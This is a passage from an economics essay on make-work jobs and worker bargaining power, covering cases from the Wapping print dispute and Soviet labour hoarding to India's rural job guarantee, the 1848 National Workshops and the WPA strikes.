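Newspaper printers in London's Fleet Street had strong bargaining power because stopping work for a few hours could cost a publisher a whole day's sales. That power depended on the publishers having nowhere else to print. Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, secretly prepared a new plant two miles away at Wapping. In a March 1986 debate (Hansard, 1986), a member of parliament accused the company of using talk of a new newspaper to conceal its plans while electricians were already doing production work at the plant.

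On 24 January 1986 about 5,500 employees went on strike, and the company dismissed them all. It moved production to Wapping, where 670 printers did the job that 6,800 people had done in Fleet Street, according to the TUC's *The Wapping Dispute*. Some of the old presses dated from 1913 and needed far more labour than the new ones, so the drop in numbers doesn't show that nine in ten of the old jobs had been make-work. At an event covered by History & Policy (2011), Tony Burke, a former local president of one of the print unions, denied that the unions had opposed new technology and said they had been negotiating over it in good faith while the company prepared to leave.

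The strikers tried to recover their leverage by picketing the plant in large numbers. The company went to court, and both main unions gave up in February 1987. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they faced contempt proceedings in which they could have lost their assets and probably gone bankrupt. *Fatally Divided?* examines how divisions on the union side contributed to the defeat. Like the Canadian firemen, the strikers couldn't stop production once the employer had other people willing and able to do the work.

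American car workers lost their surplus jobs because their employers ran out of money. General Motors and the United Auto Workers (UAW) set up the Jobs Bank in 1984, and other carmakers later adopted similar programmes. Workers whose jobs had disappeared kept most of their pay while they trained, did community work or waited. About 12,000 people were in these programmes in 2005. The carmakers and the union ended them in early 2009, when General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on government loans.

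The UAW's members still built the cars, so the union could have stopped production. But a strike could have destroyed the companies, along with the jobs of everyone the union represented.

The Jobs Bank also fits Johnson's theory poorly. Johnson expected industrial unions, which represent all of a firm's production workers, to be less likely than craft unions to demand plainly unproductive jobs. The UAW was an industrial union, yet it had won pay for idle workers two years before Johnson's paper appeared. It may have valued the programme mainly as insurance for working members, who could see that new machinery might soon replace them too.

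### Jobless protesters in Tunisia

People without jobs can also have hold-up power if they can physically block production. In Tunisia's Gafsa region, unemployed people have repeatedly stopped the mining and transport of phosphate, one of the country's main exports, especially since the 2011 revolution. The state phosphate company responded by paying for thousands of jobs in "environmental" companies. These companies were supposed to plant trees and clean up, but many of their employees had little or nothing to do.

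Protesters in the southern region of Tataouine used the same method in 2017, when they closed an oil pumping station at El Kamour. The government promised 1,500 jobs with oil companies and 3,000 with an environmental company. Protesters shut the pipeline again in 2020, saying the government had not kept its promises.

The protesters got make-work because they could interrupt valuable production. The jobs gave them no additional power to do so, since a halt to tree planting would not worry the government. They could blockade the pipeline again, but so could anyone else who lived nearby. The deals may even have encouraged other jobless people to start their own blockades.

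### Did the jobs create the power?

In most of these cases, people were able to stop needed work before they got unneeded jobs. The firemen's union could stop steam trains before it won posts on diesels, and Tunisia's protesters had no jobs when they closed the pipeline.

The west coast dockworkers' union remained powerful after selling its surplus jobs. Eleven years later it could still close almost every port on the coast for months, and hourly pay rose much faster than prices. This suggests that the surplus jobs were not the source of its power. The Canadian firemen, by contrast, still had their surplus posts in 1958 but could no longer stop the trains, and they lost in three days.

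Unneeded jobs could still have strengthened unions indirectly, by keeping up their membership and funds. Horowitz thought that losing so many members would seriously hurt the firemen's union. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that a group may accept waste to stay large. Surplus members pay dues and may vote and campaign. They are also less likely than dismissed workers to break a strike. That could have mattered on the railways, where many firemen were qualified to drive the train and might have replaced striking engineers.

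None of the sources measures how much influence unions gained in this way, but the cases suggest it was limited. The Canadian firemen's union had members and dues but lacked help from unions whose members the railway needed. Large funds can also make a union cautious. The Wapping strikers' unions gave in partly to save their assets, and the dockworkers' fund shrank each day they broke the agreement.

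The settlements also did little to keep unions large in the long run. The 1963 award and the 1960 dock agreement protected current workers but didn't require employers to replace them as they left. Johnson doubted that featherbedding could last, because younger members gain little from insisting that the employer fill an older colleague's useless post. Such a union can win its current members a comfortable retirement and still have fewer people to call out on strike each year.

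## Guaranteed employment under central planning, and what followed

Soviet factories kept more workers than their current output required, a practice economists call labour hoarding, and their managers usually wanted even more. They did this without the threat of a union strike, which had led American railways to keep surplus firemen. Labour hoarding gave Soviet workers a kind of leverage that people in make-work jobs rarely have, but it depended on a labour shortage that ended with the planned economy.

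### Why factories kept spare workers

Soviet ministries set each factory an output target, and managers' bonuses and careers depended on meeting it. The state allotted the money for wages, so an extra worker cost the managers almost nothing. The CIA's *USSR* (1987), an assessment of the Soviet workforce, describes ministries and factories bidding for as many workers as they could get. Some Soviet writers claimed that managers' pay rose with the number of posts at their factory, including empty ones.

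Spare workers were also useful because supplies arrived irregularly. Suppose a factory has to make 2,000 units in a month of 20 working days, and each worker makes one unit a day. With steady supplies it needs 100 workers. If parts don't arrive for the first four days, it needs 125 workers to finish in the remaining 16. The extra 25 have nothing to do when supplies are steady, but a manager who let them go would miss the target when parts came late. Managers also had to lend people out for the harvest and prepare for higher targets the next year.

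The Hungarian economist János Kornai proposed a more general cause. A firm has a soft budget constraint if its managers expect the state to cover its losses. Because they don't expect the firm to go bankrupt, they don't have to watch its wage bill and can keep asking for more workers, machines and materials. In Kornai's account, so many firms did this that all three became scarce. Popov, in *A Myth of Soft Budget Constraints in Socialist Economies*, disputes that socialist firms' budgets were soft. But even with no prospect of a rescue, managers who paid wages from a state allotment had little reason to avoid hoarding labour.

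The result was overstaffed factories and a labor shortage. The CIA cites a 1982 Soviet study of several industries, in which plants opened between 1976 and 1981 had 84% to 87% of their planned staff, while plants six to eight years older had 10% to 15% too many workers. A Soviet worker at a public lecture in 1987 said, "We have no unemployed workers outside our factories-they are all inside." In 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained that industry had more than 700,000 vacant posts. Poland, another planned economy, at one point had over 90 vacancies per job seeker, according to Nintil's *The Soviet Union*, a blog essay that draws on Kornai.

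Experiments in cutting staff produced similar estimates of the surplus. In 1967 the government let the Shchekino Chemical Combine cut staff without losing any of its wage fund, and use part of the savings to raise pay. Within four years the plant had released 1,039 of its 6,800 workers, or about 15%. The Belorussian Railway tried something similar in 1985, after a two-year study found that its staff wasted 10% to 22% of their working time. It released 12,000 workers, but it had already mechanised most of its loading and unloading, so many of them had probably been busy before that.

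Hoarded workers were only partly doing make-work, because their managers wanted the output they might add in a bad month. But many of the posts were wasteful for the country, since the same people could have produced more in a new plant that was short of staff. Soviet leaders knew this and still did little to move them.

### A right and a duty to work

Soviet law guaranteed every adult a job that matched their education and skills. Employees could quit with two weeks' written notice, but managers needed permission from the factory's trade union committee to dismiss anyone (Ruble, 1977). In practice, managers fired people mostly for persistent drunkenness and other serious misconduct, and most of those people soon found another job. According to the CIA, one enterprise reported that for every two people it fired for indiscipline, it hired one replacement whom another local enterprise had fired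 for similar reasons.

The American economist David Granick thought this security was a deliberate policy. Granick (1979) judged the Soviet postwar record on employment, job security and inflation "extraordinarily good" compared with that of capitalist countries. His later *Job Rights in the Soviet Union* describes a labour shortage in every region and a right to keep one's existing job, which is stronger than a right to some job. He hypothesized that Soviet leaders put these conditions ahead of most other goals. The rival explanation is that the economy was simply overheated, as capitalist economies are in a boom, when employers also hesitate to dismiss workers.

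If Granick was right, the jobs had a political value that might have protected them in a slump, whereas if the economy was merely overheated, workers were secure only while labour was scarce. The two explanations are hard to separate because planners kept demand for labour high until the system's last years.

Soviet citizens were obliged to work as well as guaranteed a job. The last Soviet constitution made conscientious work a duty of every able-bodied citizen, and other laws made it a crime to be a "social parasite", as *Labor Culture* recounts. In 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky to five years of exile and labour for parasitism, although he had been writing and translating poetry. Officials could also have dissidents dismissed from their jobs and then prosecute them for not working.

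By the 1980s some cities enforced the duty to work more systematically. In Novopolotsk, a job placement bureau worked with schools, employers and the passport office to register everyone who left a job or finished school. Anyone still out of work after three weeks could expect a visit from inspectors from the internal affairs department, who ordered them to take a job and could start legal action if they refused. The system had spread across Belorussia by August 1986, and that December the government issued a decree recommending it to other Soviet cities.

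The state had stopped paying unemployment benefit in 1930, so a worker's alternative to one state job was nearly always another. These jobs were easy to find, which put workers in a strong position against any one factory, but they still depended on the state for a living.

### What workers could get from their managers

Soviet workers had no right to strike or form independent unions. Against the Current's *Perestroika and the Working Class*, written in 1989 by a socialist critic of the Soviet system, notes that workers did organise informally and strike, but only within single workshops. Official unions helped run the workplace and gave workers no means of organising against the government.

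But workers could leave, and the labour shortage made this a serious threat. Stalin's government made it a crime in 1940 to quit a job without permission, but its successors repealed the law in 1956. After that, most people could change jobs at will, apart from new graduates, who owed the state three years in an assigned post. The historian Donald Filtzer regards changing jobs as the most effective weapon workers had. He argues in *Labor discipline and the decline of the Soviet system* that workers had no political power to change the system, but labour was so scarce that nobody could persuade or force them to work efficiently.

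Managers who wanted to keep their staff made informal concessions, which could include setting easy work quotas, overlooking absence and drinking, and paying bonuses that had little to do with performance. The CIA reports that bonuses made up nearly half of some workers' earnings, and that Moscow criticised managers for using them to attract and keep people. Professionals lost much of their pay advantage as a result. By 1986 white-collar workers earned only about 10% more than blue-collar workers on average, and in construction they earned less.

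Even a worker with little to do on most days could bargain in this way. The manager wanted that worker for the bad months and might not find a replacement, while the worker could easily find another factory. In the wage formula, the worker's outside option and value to the manager were both high, whereas neither is high for a Kuwaiti ministry clerk.

Workers took much of their share as an easier working day, which was sensible when there was little to buy in the shops. Filtzer considers the resulting inefficiency a central cause of the system's long decline. If so, Soviet workers could damage the government's plans over several decades, though they could not choose different ones.

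### Novocherkassk and the coal strikes

Workers who protested openly faced much greater danger. On 1 June 1962 the government raised the price of meat by up to 30% and butter by 25%. An electric locomotive plant in the southern city of Novocherkassk had recently cut many workers' pay by raising work quotas, and its workers walked out. The next day thousands marched to the city centre, where soldiers opened fire and killed at least 24 people. Courts later sentenced seven people to death, and the authorities hid the killings from the public until the late 1980s.

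In July 1989 coal miners in the Siberian town of Mezhdurechensk stopped work over poor pay and shortages of food and soap. The strike spread to the other main coalfields within two weeks, and roughly 400,000 miners took part. The government sent senior officials to negotiate and promised more food and consumer goods, better pay for night shifts and more independence for the mines. In October the Soviet legislature recognised a right to strike, though not in several essential industries. The government was slow to keep some of its promises, and miners struck again in 1991, when many also demanded Gorbachev's resignation.

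The miners had hold-up power, since steelworks and power stations depended on their coal. But the Novocherkassk workers also did useful work, and the government still had soldiers fire on them. The 1962 protest was confined to one city that soldiers could seal off, while the 1989 strikes covered coalfields thousands of kilometres apart. Gorbachev had also allowed more open criticism and was much less willing than earlier leaders to use force. So the country's need for the miners' work doesn't fully explain the different outcomes.

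Soviet leaders kept the official prices of meat and dairy products almost unchanged until 1991, at a growing cost in subsidies, probably in part because they feared another protest like the one in Novocherkassk. The threat that workers posed to the government may therefore have benefited everyone who bought meat, whether or not they would ever have protested.

### Whether security bought political quiet

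Many Western scholars described a "social contract" in the decades after Stalin, in which the state provided secure jobs, stable prices and social services, and workers stayed out of politics in return. This is hard to test because nobody wrote the bargain down, and a frightened population would also have stayed out of politics.

In *The Soviet social contract and why it failed*, the political scientist Linda Cook examines policy on job security, retail prices and social subsidies, and identifies moments when leaders had to commit more resources or let workers lose some of what the supposed bargain promised them. If security was only a by-product of planning, leaders should have abandoned it once it conflicted with other goals. Cook finds that under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, they generally committed the resources, which supports the idea that they felt bound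 by a bargain.

Gorbachev's reforms strained the bargain. A new pay system in 1987 raised wage rates but left enterprises to fund the increases through savings, including staff cuts. A senior labour official expected up to 3 million people to lose their posts by 1990. The CIA had already noted reports of labour disturbances over lost bonuses, higher quotas and planned job cuts. The miners went on strike in 1989, mainly over living conditions and pay rather than dismissals.

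Cook and Dimitrov later returned to the question with evidence from Soviet archives and concluded that communist leaders deliberately looked after people's consumption to stay in office. The archival evidence is better for establishing what rulers believed than for explaining why workers stayed quiet.

Events in the countryside after 1991 also raise doubts. State support for farming shrank and rural living standards plunged, but rural Russians remained politically quiet. Wegren, in *The Rise, Fall and Post-Soviet Transformation of the Rural Social Contract*, argues that a new contract had replaced the old one. That is possible, but if people are quiet both when the state supports them and when it cuts that support, we can't infer much from their silence about whether they accepted a bargain. They may also have stayed quiet out of habit or fear, or because organising was difficult.

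### Russia kept the jobs and cut the pay

When central planning ended, almost everyone expected mass unemployment. Experts commonly predicted that a quarter of the Russian workforce would become unemployed, and in November 1991 the labour minister forecast that about 30 million people would lose their jobs in the first year of reform. *Labor Market Adjustment* (Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov, 2011) shows that the outcome was very different.

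| Russia in the 1990s | Change |
|---|---|
| GDP, 1991 to 1998 | Down 40% |
| Employment, 1991 to 1998 | Down by less than 15% |
| Annual working hours, first five years | Down 12% |
| Real wages | Down by half to two-thirds, depending on the price index |
| Unemployment rate, 1992 to 1998 | Up from 5.2% to 13.3% |

Employers cut pay without cutting jobs by letting inflation erode wages, reducing bonuses, putting people on short hours or unpaid leave, and paying late. They laid off only 1% to 2.5% of their staff a year. Another 16% to 25% were recorded as leaving voluntarily, but some employers pushed people to resign to avoid paying severance.

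Some economists explained the small number of layoffs by saying that Soviet-trained managers felt responsible for their workers, who depended on the firm for housing and other benefits. Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov doubt that this explains much. Even in the worst of the slump, firms hired the equivalent of 20% to 25% of their workforce each year, so they could have shrunk quickly by leaving vacancies unfilled.

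Labour had become so cheap that employers could keep many workers despite the fall in output. If output falls from 100 to 60 and employment from 100 to 85, output per worker falls to about 71. Real wages fell further, to between 33 and 50. Many jobs that would have been unprofitable at the old wage were worth keeping at the new one, so they were not all make-work. The government also preferred lower wages to mass layoffs, which it saw as a threat to political stability. It set the minimum wage at less than 10% of the average wage for most of the decade and kept unemployment benefits low, so workers had little to fall back on if they refused a pay cut.

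Late payment was the harshest of these methods. In *How Late to Pay?*, Earle and Sabirianova (2002) tracked it from 1994 to 1996 using a national household survey. About 40% of employees were owed wages in 1994 and 1995, and about 60% in 1996, when those affected were owed an average of 3.3 months' pay. Employees who were owed wages in both 1994 and 1995 had a nearly 90% chance of being owed wages in 1996. Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov report that by mid-1998 employers were paying about two-thirds of workers late.

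A lack of cash, which managers often blamed, explains only part of the unpaid wages. Earle and Sabirianova found that, among 243 mostly large or rural employers with at least four respondents each, nearly half owed wages to some staff but not others. Long-serving workers were more likely to go unpaid, which suggests that managers delayed the pay of people who seemed unlikely to leave. Managers could also profit from the delay, because government bills paid 30% to 150% interest.

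Workers put up with late pay partly because those who quit usually lost any chance of getting their back pay. Suppose a worker earns 100 a month, is owed 300, and expects to recover half of it by staying. A job that pays 110 would bring in an extra 10 a month, so it would take 15 months to make up for the lost 150. Moving is even less attractive if the new employer is also likely to pay late. Earle and Sabirianova found that unpaid workers were less inclined to quit in areas where late payment was common, so each firm that stopped paying on time made it easier for its neighbours to do the same.

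Many Russians still changed jobs in the 1990s, as they had under planning, but threatening to leave no longer gained them much. Collective action was also weak. Almost all workers belonged to unions at the start of the decade, but those unions had little experience of opposing employers, and strikes were fairly rare given how many people had not received their wages. In May 1998 unpaid miners won promises of money by blocking railway lines, including the Trans-Siberian. Like the jobless protesters in Tunisia, they had stopped something that other people needed.

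Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov give the Russian approach some credit for spreading the losses widely and avoiding large social conflicts. But it left many working people poor, kept weak firms in business and slowed the creation of better jobs. Employees kept their jobs and colleagues, and sometimes benefits from the firm, but lost much of their pay.

### China cut the jobs

China took almost the opposite course. Its state firms had offered permanent jobs with housing, health care and a pension, an arrangement known as the "iron rice bowl". By the mid-1990s many of these firms were losing money. The government kept control of the largest ones and let thousands of smaller ones merge, close or be privatized.

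Employment in the urban state sector, which includes government offices as well as firms, fell from about 113 million in 1995 to about 69 million in 2003. Some of the people no longer counted had retired, and others still worked at firms that had left state ownership. By the government's count, state firms laid off 28.18 million workers between 1998 and 2003. Many at first remained formally attached to their old employer, which was supposed to pay them a small living allowance for up to three years while they looked for other work.

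Workers protested in many cities, usually over unpaid wages, pensions and severance. The largest protests came in the north-east in March 2002. Tens of thousands of former oil workers gathered in Daqing, and metalworkers from a bankrupt factory led marches through Liaoyang. Officials often paid some of the money owed and arrested the organisers. A court sentenced two of the Liaoyang leaders to seven and four years in prison.

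The protests won payments in some places but didn't stop the layoffs. Most of the protesters had already lost their jobs, so they couldn't halt production, and China's growing private and export industries could manage without them. Those industries mostly hired younger people from the countryside, which left many older state workers with few good alternatives. The government may also have found the layoffs less dangerous because the economy was growing quickly and protesters in one city rarely joined those in another.

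The fear of unrest persisted, and Chinese state firms have more recently hired people where officials expect it. *Toward a New Social Contract in China* argues that the old system of entitlements continued to shape social policy in China and Russia. Even so, the layoffs are strong evidence that a government can withdraw a job guarantee from tens of millions of people if it is willing to use force against the organisers and if most of the people affected are no longer needed where they work.

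### Surplus in a factory and surplus in an economy

Soviet economists insisted that their country had no surplus of workers, though some were in the wrong place. Iagodkin and Maslova (1965), in *Using Manpower Released Due to Technical Progress*, argued that under socialism new machinery could reduce the need for labour in a factory or industry but not in society as a whole. The coal industry lost 94,400 jobs between 1958 and 1962, but total employment grew from 99.1 million in 1959 to 107 million in 1964. In the Chelyabinsk region, new methods displaced 15,500 workers in 1961, but only 3,000 of them had to leave their enterprise.

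Iagodkin and Maslova were repeating official doctrine, but they admitted that it was harder to place people in small towns without new industry. As a contrast, they cited a British forecast that complete automation in the capitalist world would leave at least 60% of workers without work within 20 years. They were nevertheless broadly right about the Soviet Union of their time, because other employers wanted the workers whom one factory could spare.

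That demand gave Soviet workers their bargaining power. A surplus worker at an old plant could threaten to leave because a newer plant was short of staff. If every plant had as many people as it could use, the manager would be glad to see that worker go. A law could still forbid dismissals and require everyone to report for work, but workers would have nowhere else to go.

Russia in the 1990s was a partial test of this, since demand for labour fell in most of the economy at once while the Soviet labour code remained in force. One international index ranked Russia's job protection the strictest of all the countries it covered, scoring it 0.83 against a median of 0.44. Employers largely ignored the code. They kept people formally employed but stopped paying them on time. Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov found that in a later survey only 3% of judges and 8% of employers' representatives thought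 compliance with these rules was no problem.

Russian workers' position improved when the economy did. Real wages tripled between 1999 and 2007, and by mid-2008 employers owed less than 2% of a month's wages in back pay. Unions had not grown stronger over that period, and the rules on dismissal had hardly changed. Workers recovered much of what they had lost because employers needed them again, and people whose labor was permanently unnecessary could not count on that.

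## Public works and job guarantees: wages and organisation

Russian workers had to wait for employers to need them again before their wages recovered. Public works might help people sooner, because someone who can take a public job can more easily refuse a bad private one. Public works also bring many people together under one employer, which can make it easier to organise. Both effects are possible even if nobody needs what the workers produce. The effect on wages should be strongest under a job guarantee, a legal promise of paid public work to anyone in a defined group who asks for it.

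### How a guarantee can raise private wages

A guarantee can raise the pay of people who never use it, because private employers have to compete with the public job. *A Theory of Employment Guarantees* (Basu, Chau and Kanbur, 2006) models a labour market in which looking for a job and travelling to it costs some people more than others. To hire more staff, an employer has to attract people with higher costs, which means paying everyone more. If there are few employers, each has a reason to hire fewer people and keep wages low.

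Suppose there is one employer, each worker produces 100, and the cost of getting a job ranges evenly from 0 for the best-placed worker to 200 for the worst-placed. The employer makes the most profit by paying 50, which attracts a quarter of the workers. The table shows the effects of different job guarantees.

| Public job on offer | Private wage | Share of people in private jobs | Share in public jobs |
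|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25% | 0% |
| Pays 80 and is as hard to get as a private job | 80 | 40% | 0% |
| Pays 60 and costs half as much to get | 80 | 20% | 40% |
| Pays 110 and is as hard to get as a private job | No private jobs | 0% | 55% |

In this example, a public wage of 80 costs the government nothing, because the employer has to match it or lose every worker, and still makes 20 on each. Private employment rises because the higher wage attracts more people and the employer can no longer keep pay down by hiring fewer of them. But a guaranteed job that is too convenient draws people away from private jobs, and one that pays more than workers produce for the employer ends private employment.

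When some people do take the public jobs, the private wage depends on the worker's output *a*, the public wage *g*, and *n*, which is one divided by the number of employers:

**private wage = (a + n × g) / (1 + n)**

With one employer and a public wage of 60, this gives the wage of 80 in the table. With ten employers, the wage would be about 91 without the guarantee and 96 with it. A guarantee therefore raises wages most where employers face little competition for workers.

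### The threat of dismissal

In *Political Aspects of Full Employment*, a 1943 article based on a lecture in Cambridge, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki considered what would happen if governments used public spending to keep everyone in work permanently. He thought secure employment would change who had authority at work. "The sack" would lose its force as a punishment, because a dismissed worker could soon find another job. Workers would become more confident and strike more often for better pay and conditions.

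Kalecki expected profits to be higher on average under permanent full employment than in an economy left to itself, and he thought wage increases would be more likely to raise prices than to reduce profits. He thought employers would still resist permanent full employment because they cared more about factory discipline and political stability than about profits. According to The Political Quarterly's *Rediscovering Kalecki*, he expected businesses in democracies to favour more limited measures, such as encouraging private investment.

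Managers in Soviet factories struggled to discipline workers who could easily move to another plant, which supports the first part of the argument. But a job guarantee protects workers less than full employment does. A worker who earns 100 and would fall back on a public job paying 40 still has good reason to fear dismissal.

Employers have sometimes behaved as Kalecki predicted. Landholders in India vehemently opposed the introduction of the country's rural job guarantee, according to Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings*. In the United States, a 1936 report reproduced by Middlebury College describes white housewives who repeatedly asked officials to cut relief work so that more Black women would have to work as servants. Officials cut it and told the Black women to take the jobs they were offered or lose all relief. Some paid as little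 as $2.50 a week, which left families with less than half of what the women had earned on relief projects.

### What happened to wages in India

India's rural guarantee of 100 days' unskilled work a year became law in 2005. It began in 200 districts and later spread to all rural areas. In *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, Imbert and Papp (2015) compared districts that received it earlier with those that received it later. They found that public hiring displaced some private work and raised private wages. Poor households' gains from higher wages were large relative to participants' direct gains from the programme.

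A later experiment found a bigger effect on incomes. The government of the southern state of Andhra Pradesh was introducing biometric cards to make payments under the guarantee more reliable. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) measured the effects of the cards using the random order in which 157 sub-districts, each with about 60,000 people, received them. The reform raised the earnings of households registered for the guarantee by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%.

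Only 14% of the income gains came from the programme. A household that had been earning 100 gained about 2 from public work and 12 from other sources, mainly higher private wages and more private employment. In a 2016 draft, Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that private wages rose by 6.2% and that the lowest wage people would accept rose by a similar amount. Both increases would be expected if workers were using a more reliable public job as an outside option.

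Private employment fell in the first study and rose in the second. Basu and colleagues' model allows for both, since a guarantee can draw workers away from private employers or force those employers to compete for them. An earlier version of the experimental paper reports that employment rose more where fewer people owned most of the land, which suggests that employers there had been keeping wages and hiring down. Other causes could have contributed, since Muralidharan and colleagues also found rapid growth in businesses outside farming, probably because people had more money to spend locally.

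The Indian results differ from those in Austria, where higher unemployment benefits hardly changed wages. This may be because many Indian farm labourers work by the day, so they can compare a farmer's offer with a public job each time they look for work, while an Austrian employee in a long-term job would have to quit first. If this explanation is right, a guarantee would raise wages less in countries where most people have permanent jobs.

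### If private employers stop hiring

A guarantee that offered only make-work could still raise private wages, as long as private employers wanted workers. In the example with one employer, if the government cut the public wage from 80 to 40, the private wage would fall only to 50, the wage the employer would have paid without a guarantee.

Now suppose that machines become so cheap that a worker is worth only 30 to the employer. Without a job guarantee, the employer would pay 15. At a public wage of 80, everyone who works has a public job. If the government cuts that wage to 40, they still depend on the government, because no private employer will pay more than 30. As the value of private work approaches zero, the government can set the public wage as it chooses, and workers can no longer bargain by threatening to leave for a private job.

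The same limit applies to the supplementary jobs that Restrepo expects people to keep after AGI. A guarantee could raise a low wage only up to the cost of automating the job. If it paid more, the employer would automate the job and the worker would have to rely on the public one.

Basu and colleagues find that if a planner wants to employ more people than a competitive market would, it should keep the public wage close to the poverty line to displace as few private jobs as possible. If there are no private jobs to displace, that reason for low pay disappears, and the government might pay generously. But workers would need some way to influence the government, since they could no longer use offers from other employers to bargain.

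### The National Workshops of 1848

Organisation is one possible source of such influence. In February 1848 a revolution in Paris overthrew the French king, and the new provisional government promised work to every citizen. It set up the National Workshops for the unemployed, who mostly moved earth. Enrolment grew from about 25,000 in March to more than 100,000 by late May, far more than the government could find work for. Members received two francs on days when they worked and one franc on days when there was no work, so the government was paying many of them mainly to prevent unrest.

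The director, a young engineer named Émile Thomas, organised the workers like an army. He grouped small squads into brigades and brigades into companies, and the workers elected their lower-ranking leaders. Thomas also set up meetings of workshop delegates, partly to keep members away from more radical groups. For a time, this gave the government some influence over many poor and discontented people.

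In April, voters elected a more conservative assembly, which saw the Workshops as expensive and dangerous. Officials dismissed Thomas in late May. On 21 June the government ordered younger unmarried members to join the army and told others to prepare to leave for work in the provinces. Barricades went up two days later. By 26 June the army had crushed the rising, and thousands of people had been killed or wounded. The government closed the Workshops in early July.

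Many of the insurgents felt that the government had broken its promise. *The People of June, 1848* (Lees and Tilly, 1972) opens with a statement that the men put in power in February had promised "a democratic and social republic". The sociologist Mark Traugott argues that organisation mattered too. He compared the Workshops' members with the Mobile Guard, which recruited young Parisian workers from much the same class but fought for the government in June. Because such similar groups behaved so differently, he thought that their experience inside each organisation had shaped their loyalties.

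In Traugott's account, the government lost the influence it had built up among the Workshops' members when it dismissed Thomas and grew more hostile, and civil disobedience quickly became rebellion. The government's fear that the Workshops would turn against it became a "self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in *Choosing June*, Age of Revolutions, 2021). Some Marxist historians have claimed that the government provoked the rising deliberately, but Traugott didn't take a position on that.

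The Workshops gave their members leaders, regular meetings and a shared grievance, even though the work was of little value to anyone. But most members probably didn't fight in the rising, since historians usually put the number of insurgents at 50,000 or fewer. Some had good reason to stay at home, because the Workshops were still paying them during the fighting. The insurgents failed to save the jobs, and the constitution adopted that November left out the right to work that an earlier draft had contained.

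### Strikes by American relief workers

The Works Progress Administration (WPA), which President Roosevelt created in 1935, was much larger. According to Sherwood (2022), it employed 3.3 million people at its peak in 1938. Its workers built roads and public buildings and sewed more than 300 million garments. Erickson, a labour economist who taught on a WPA project in Minneapolis, thought much of the other work was dubious.

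WPA workers soon began to organise. In 1935 about 2,000 bricklayers, carpenters and other skilled workers in New York walked out even though their monthly pay was rising by half. TIME's *Labor* explains that under the previous relief scheme they had worked at union hourly rates until they earned $60 a month. The WPA offered up to $93.50 a month but required at least 120 hours, which came to at most about 78 cents an hour. The strikers feared that cheap public labour would undermine the union wage in private construction. The WPA later returned to local hourly rates, and skilled workers again worked only the hours needed to earn their monthly pay.

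The unskilled and unemployed had their own union, the Workers Alliance of America. In 1936 it merged with the Communist-led Unemployment Councils, and 500 delegates attended its 1938 convention in Cleveland, as TIME's *National Affairs* reported. Its members' status was unclear because the WPA treated them partly as public employees and partly as relief recipients. *Contesting the Status of Relief Workers during the New Deal* (2005) argues that this ambiguity encouraged them to mobilise by giving them something to contest. A government may find it easier to control people it clearly labels as dependants.

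In the summer of 1939, Congress passed a law requiring everyone on the WPA to work 130 hours a month for their monthly pay, which halved the hourly rate of some skilled workers. The law also required the WPA to lay off non-veterans who had worked there for 18 months without a break, and cut its budget so much that it had to eliminate more than a million jobs. On 5 July workers began to walk out, apparently without any central plan. The New York Times estimated that 100,000 to 125,000 joined the strike, or roughly one in twenty people on the payroll.

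The government ordered the dismissal of anyone who stayed away from work for five days and threatened to deny them relief. Within a week it had sent thousands of dismissal notices, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Thousands Dismissed* (1939). On 14 July police in Minneapolis fired on a crowd outside a sewing project and killed an elderly man who was on relief. Roosevelt said that day, "You cannot strike against the government", although no federal law then banned such strikes.

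Most strikers in Minneapolis and St. Paul returned on 21 July under an agreement that let dismissed workers get their jobs back if they swore they had done nothing illegal, but the longer hours remained. A federal grand jury then indicted 162 people for intimidating other workers or conspiring to do so. Courts convicted 32 of them and sent 15 to prison for between 30 days and eight months. Prosecutors dropped most of the other cases, including Erickson's, so his account is not neutral, but he documents it closely.

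The strikers had little leverage because stopping most projects inconvenienced few people and Congress had already told the WPA to cut its workforce. People would have noticed a stoppage in nursery schools and hospitals, but the workers there agreed to stay on the job. The average number of workers on the WPA payroll fell from 3.45 million in the second half of 1938 to 2.02 million in the second half of 1939.

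Unions outside the WPA gave the strikers most of their support. The building trades backed the walkout to protect their own pay. In Minneapolis, unions contributed nearly all of the more than $25,000 spent on the defence, and a labour association pledged its building to get people out on bail. Piven and Cloward argue in *The unemployed workers' movement* that the unemployed won less through formal organisation than through disruptive protests early in the Depression, before leaders turned to lobbying and the WPA gave many of them jobs.

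The Workshops' members frightened the French government more than the WPA strikers frightened Roosevelt. They lived in the capital, where a revolution had succeeded months before, while the WPA's workers were spread across a country with a stable government. Bringing workers together seems to have made protest easier in both countries, but neither group kept the terms of its employment. The WPA closed in 1943, after the war had created enough other jobs.

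### How long a legal right to work lasts

India's guarantee was more durable than either of these schemes because it made work a legal right. A household that asked for work and didn't get it within 15 days could claim an unemployment allowance from the state government. The law lasted 20 years and survived a change of ruling party. The government introduced a bill to replace it on 16 December 2025, and the president signed it four days later, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. The new law, known as VB-G RAM G, took effect on 1 July 2026.

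| | 2005 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Days of work per household each year | 100 | 125 |
| If the government provides no work within 15 days | Unemployment allowance | Unemployment allowance |
| Funding | Central government paid all unskilled wages and most other costs | States pay 40% in most of the country |
| Amount of work | Depended on how many people asked | Central government sets each state's budget, and states pay for anything above it |
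| Busy farming seasons | Work could continue | States can pause the work |

Supporters and critics disagree about whether this is still a guarantee. PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* notes that the bill increased the number of days and kept the unemployment allowance. BOOM's *Centre Introduces VB-G RAM G Bill To Replace MGNREGA* goes too far in claiming that the bill provides no statutory right to work, since the promise of 125 days is in the law. The change in funding is a better reason for concern, because a state that has used up its central budget must now pay for each additional day of work itself.

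Basu and colleagues anticipated this problem, pointing out that a law can fix the wage but leave officials to decide how easy it is to get a job. Maharashtra, an Indian state with an older guarantee, raised the wage and then provided fewer jobs. Employers who expect officials to ration the work have less reason to match the public wage. A guarantee is therefore believable only if the government would rather hire people than turn them away. In their model, a government that cares about poverty can achieve a more efficient result than one that cares only about efficiency, because employers take its promise more seriously.

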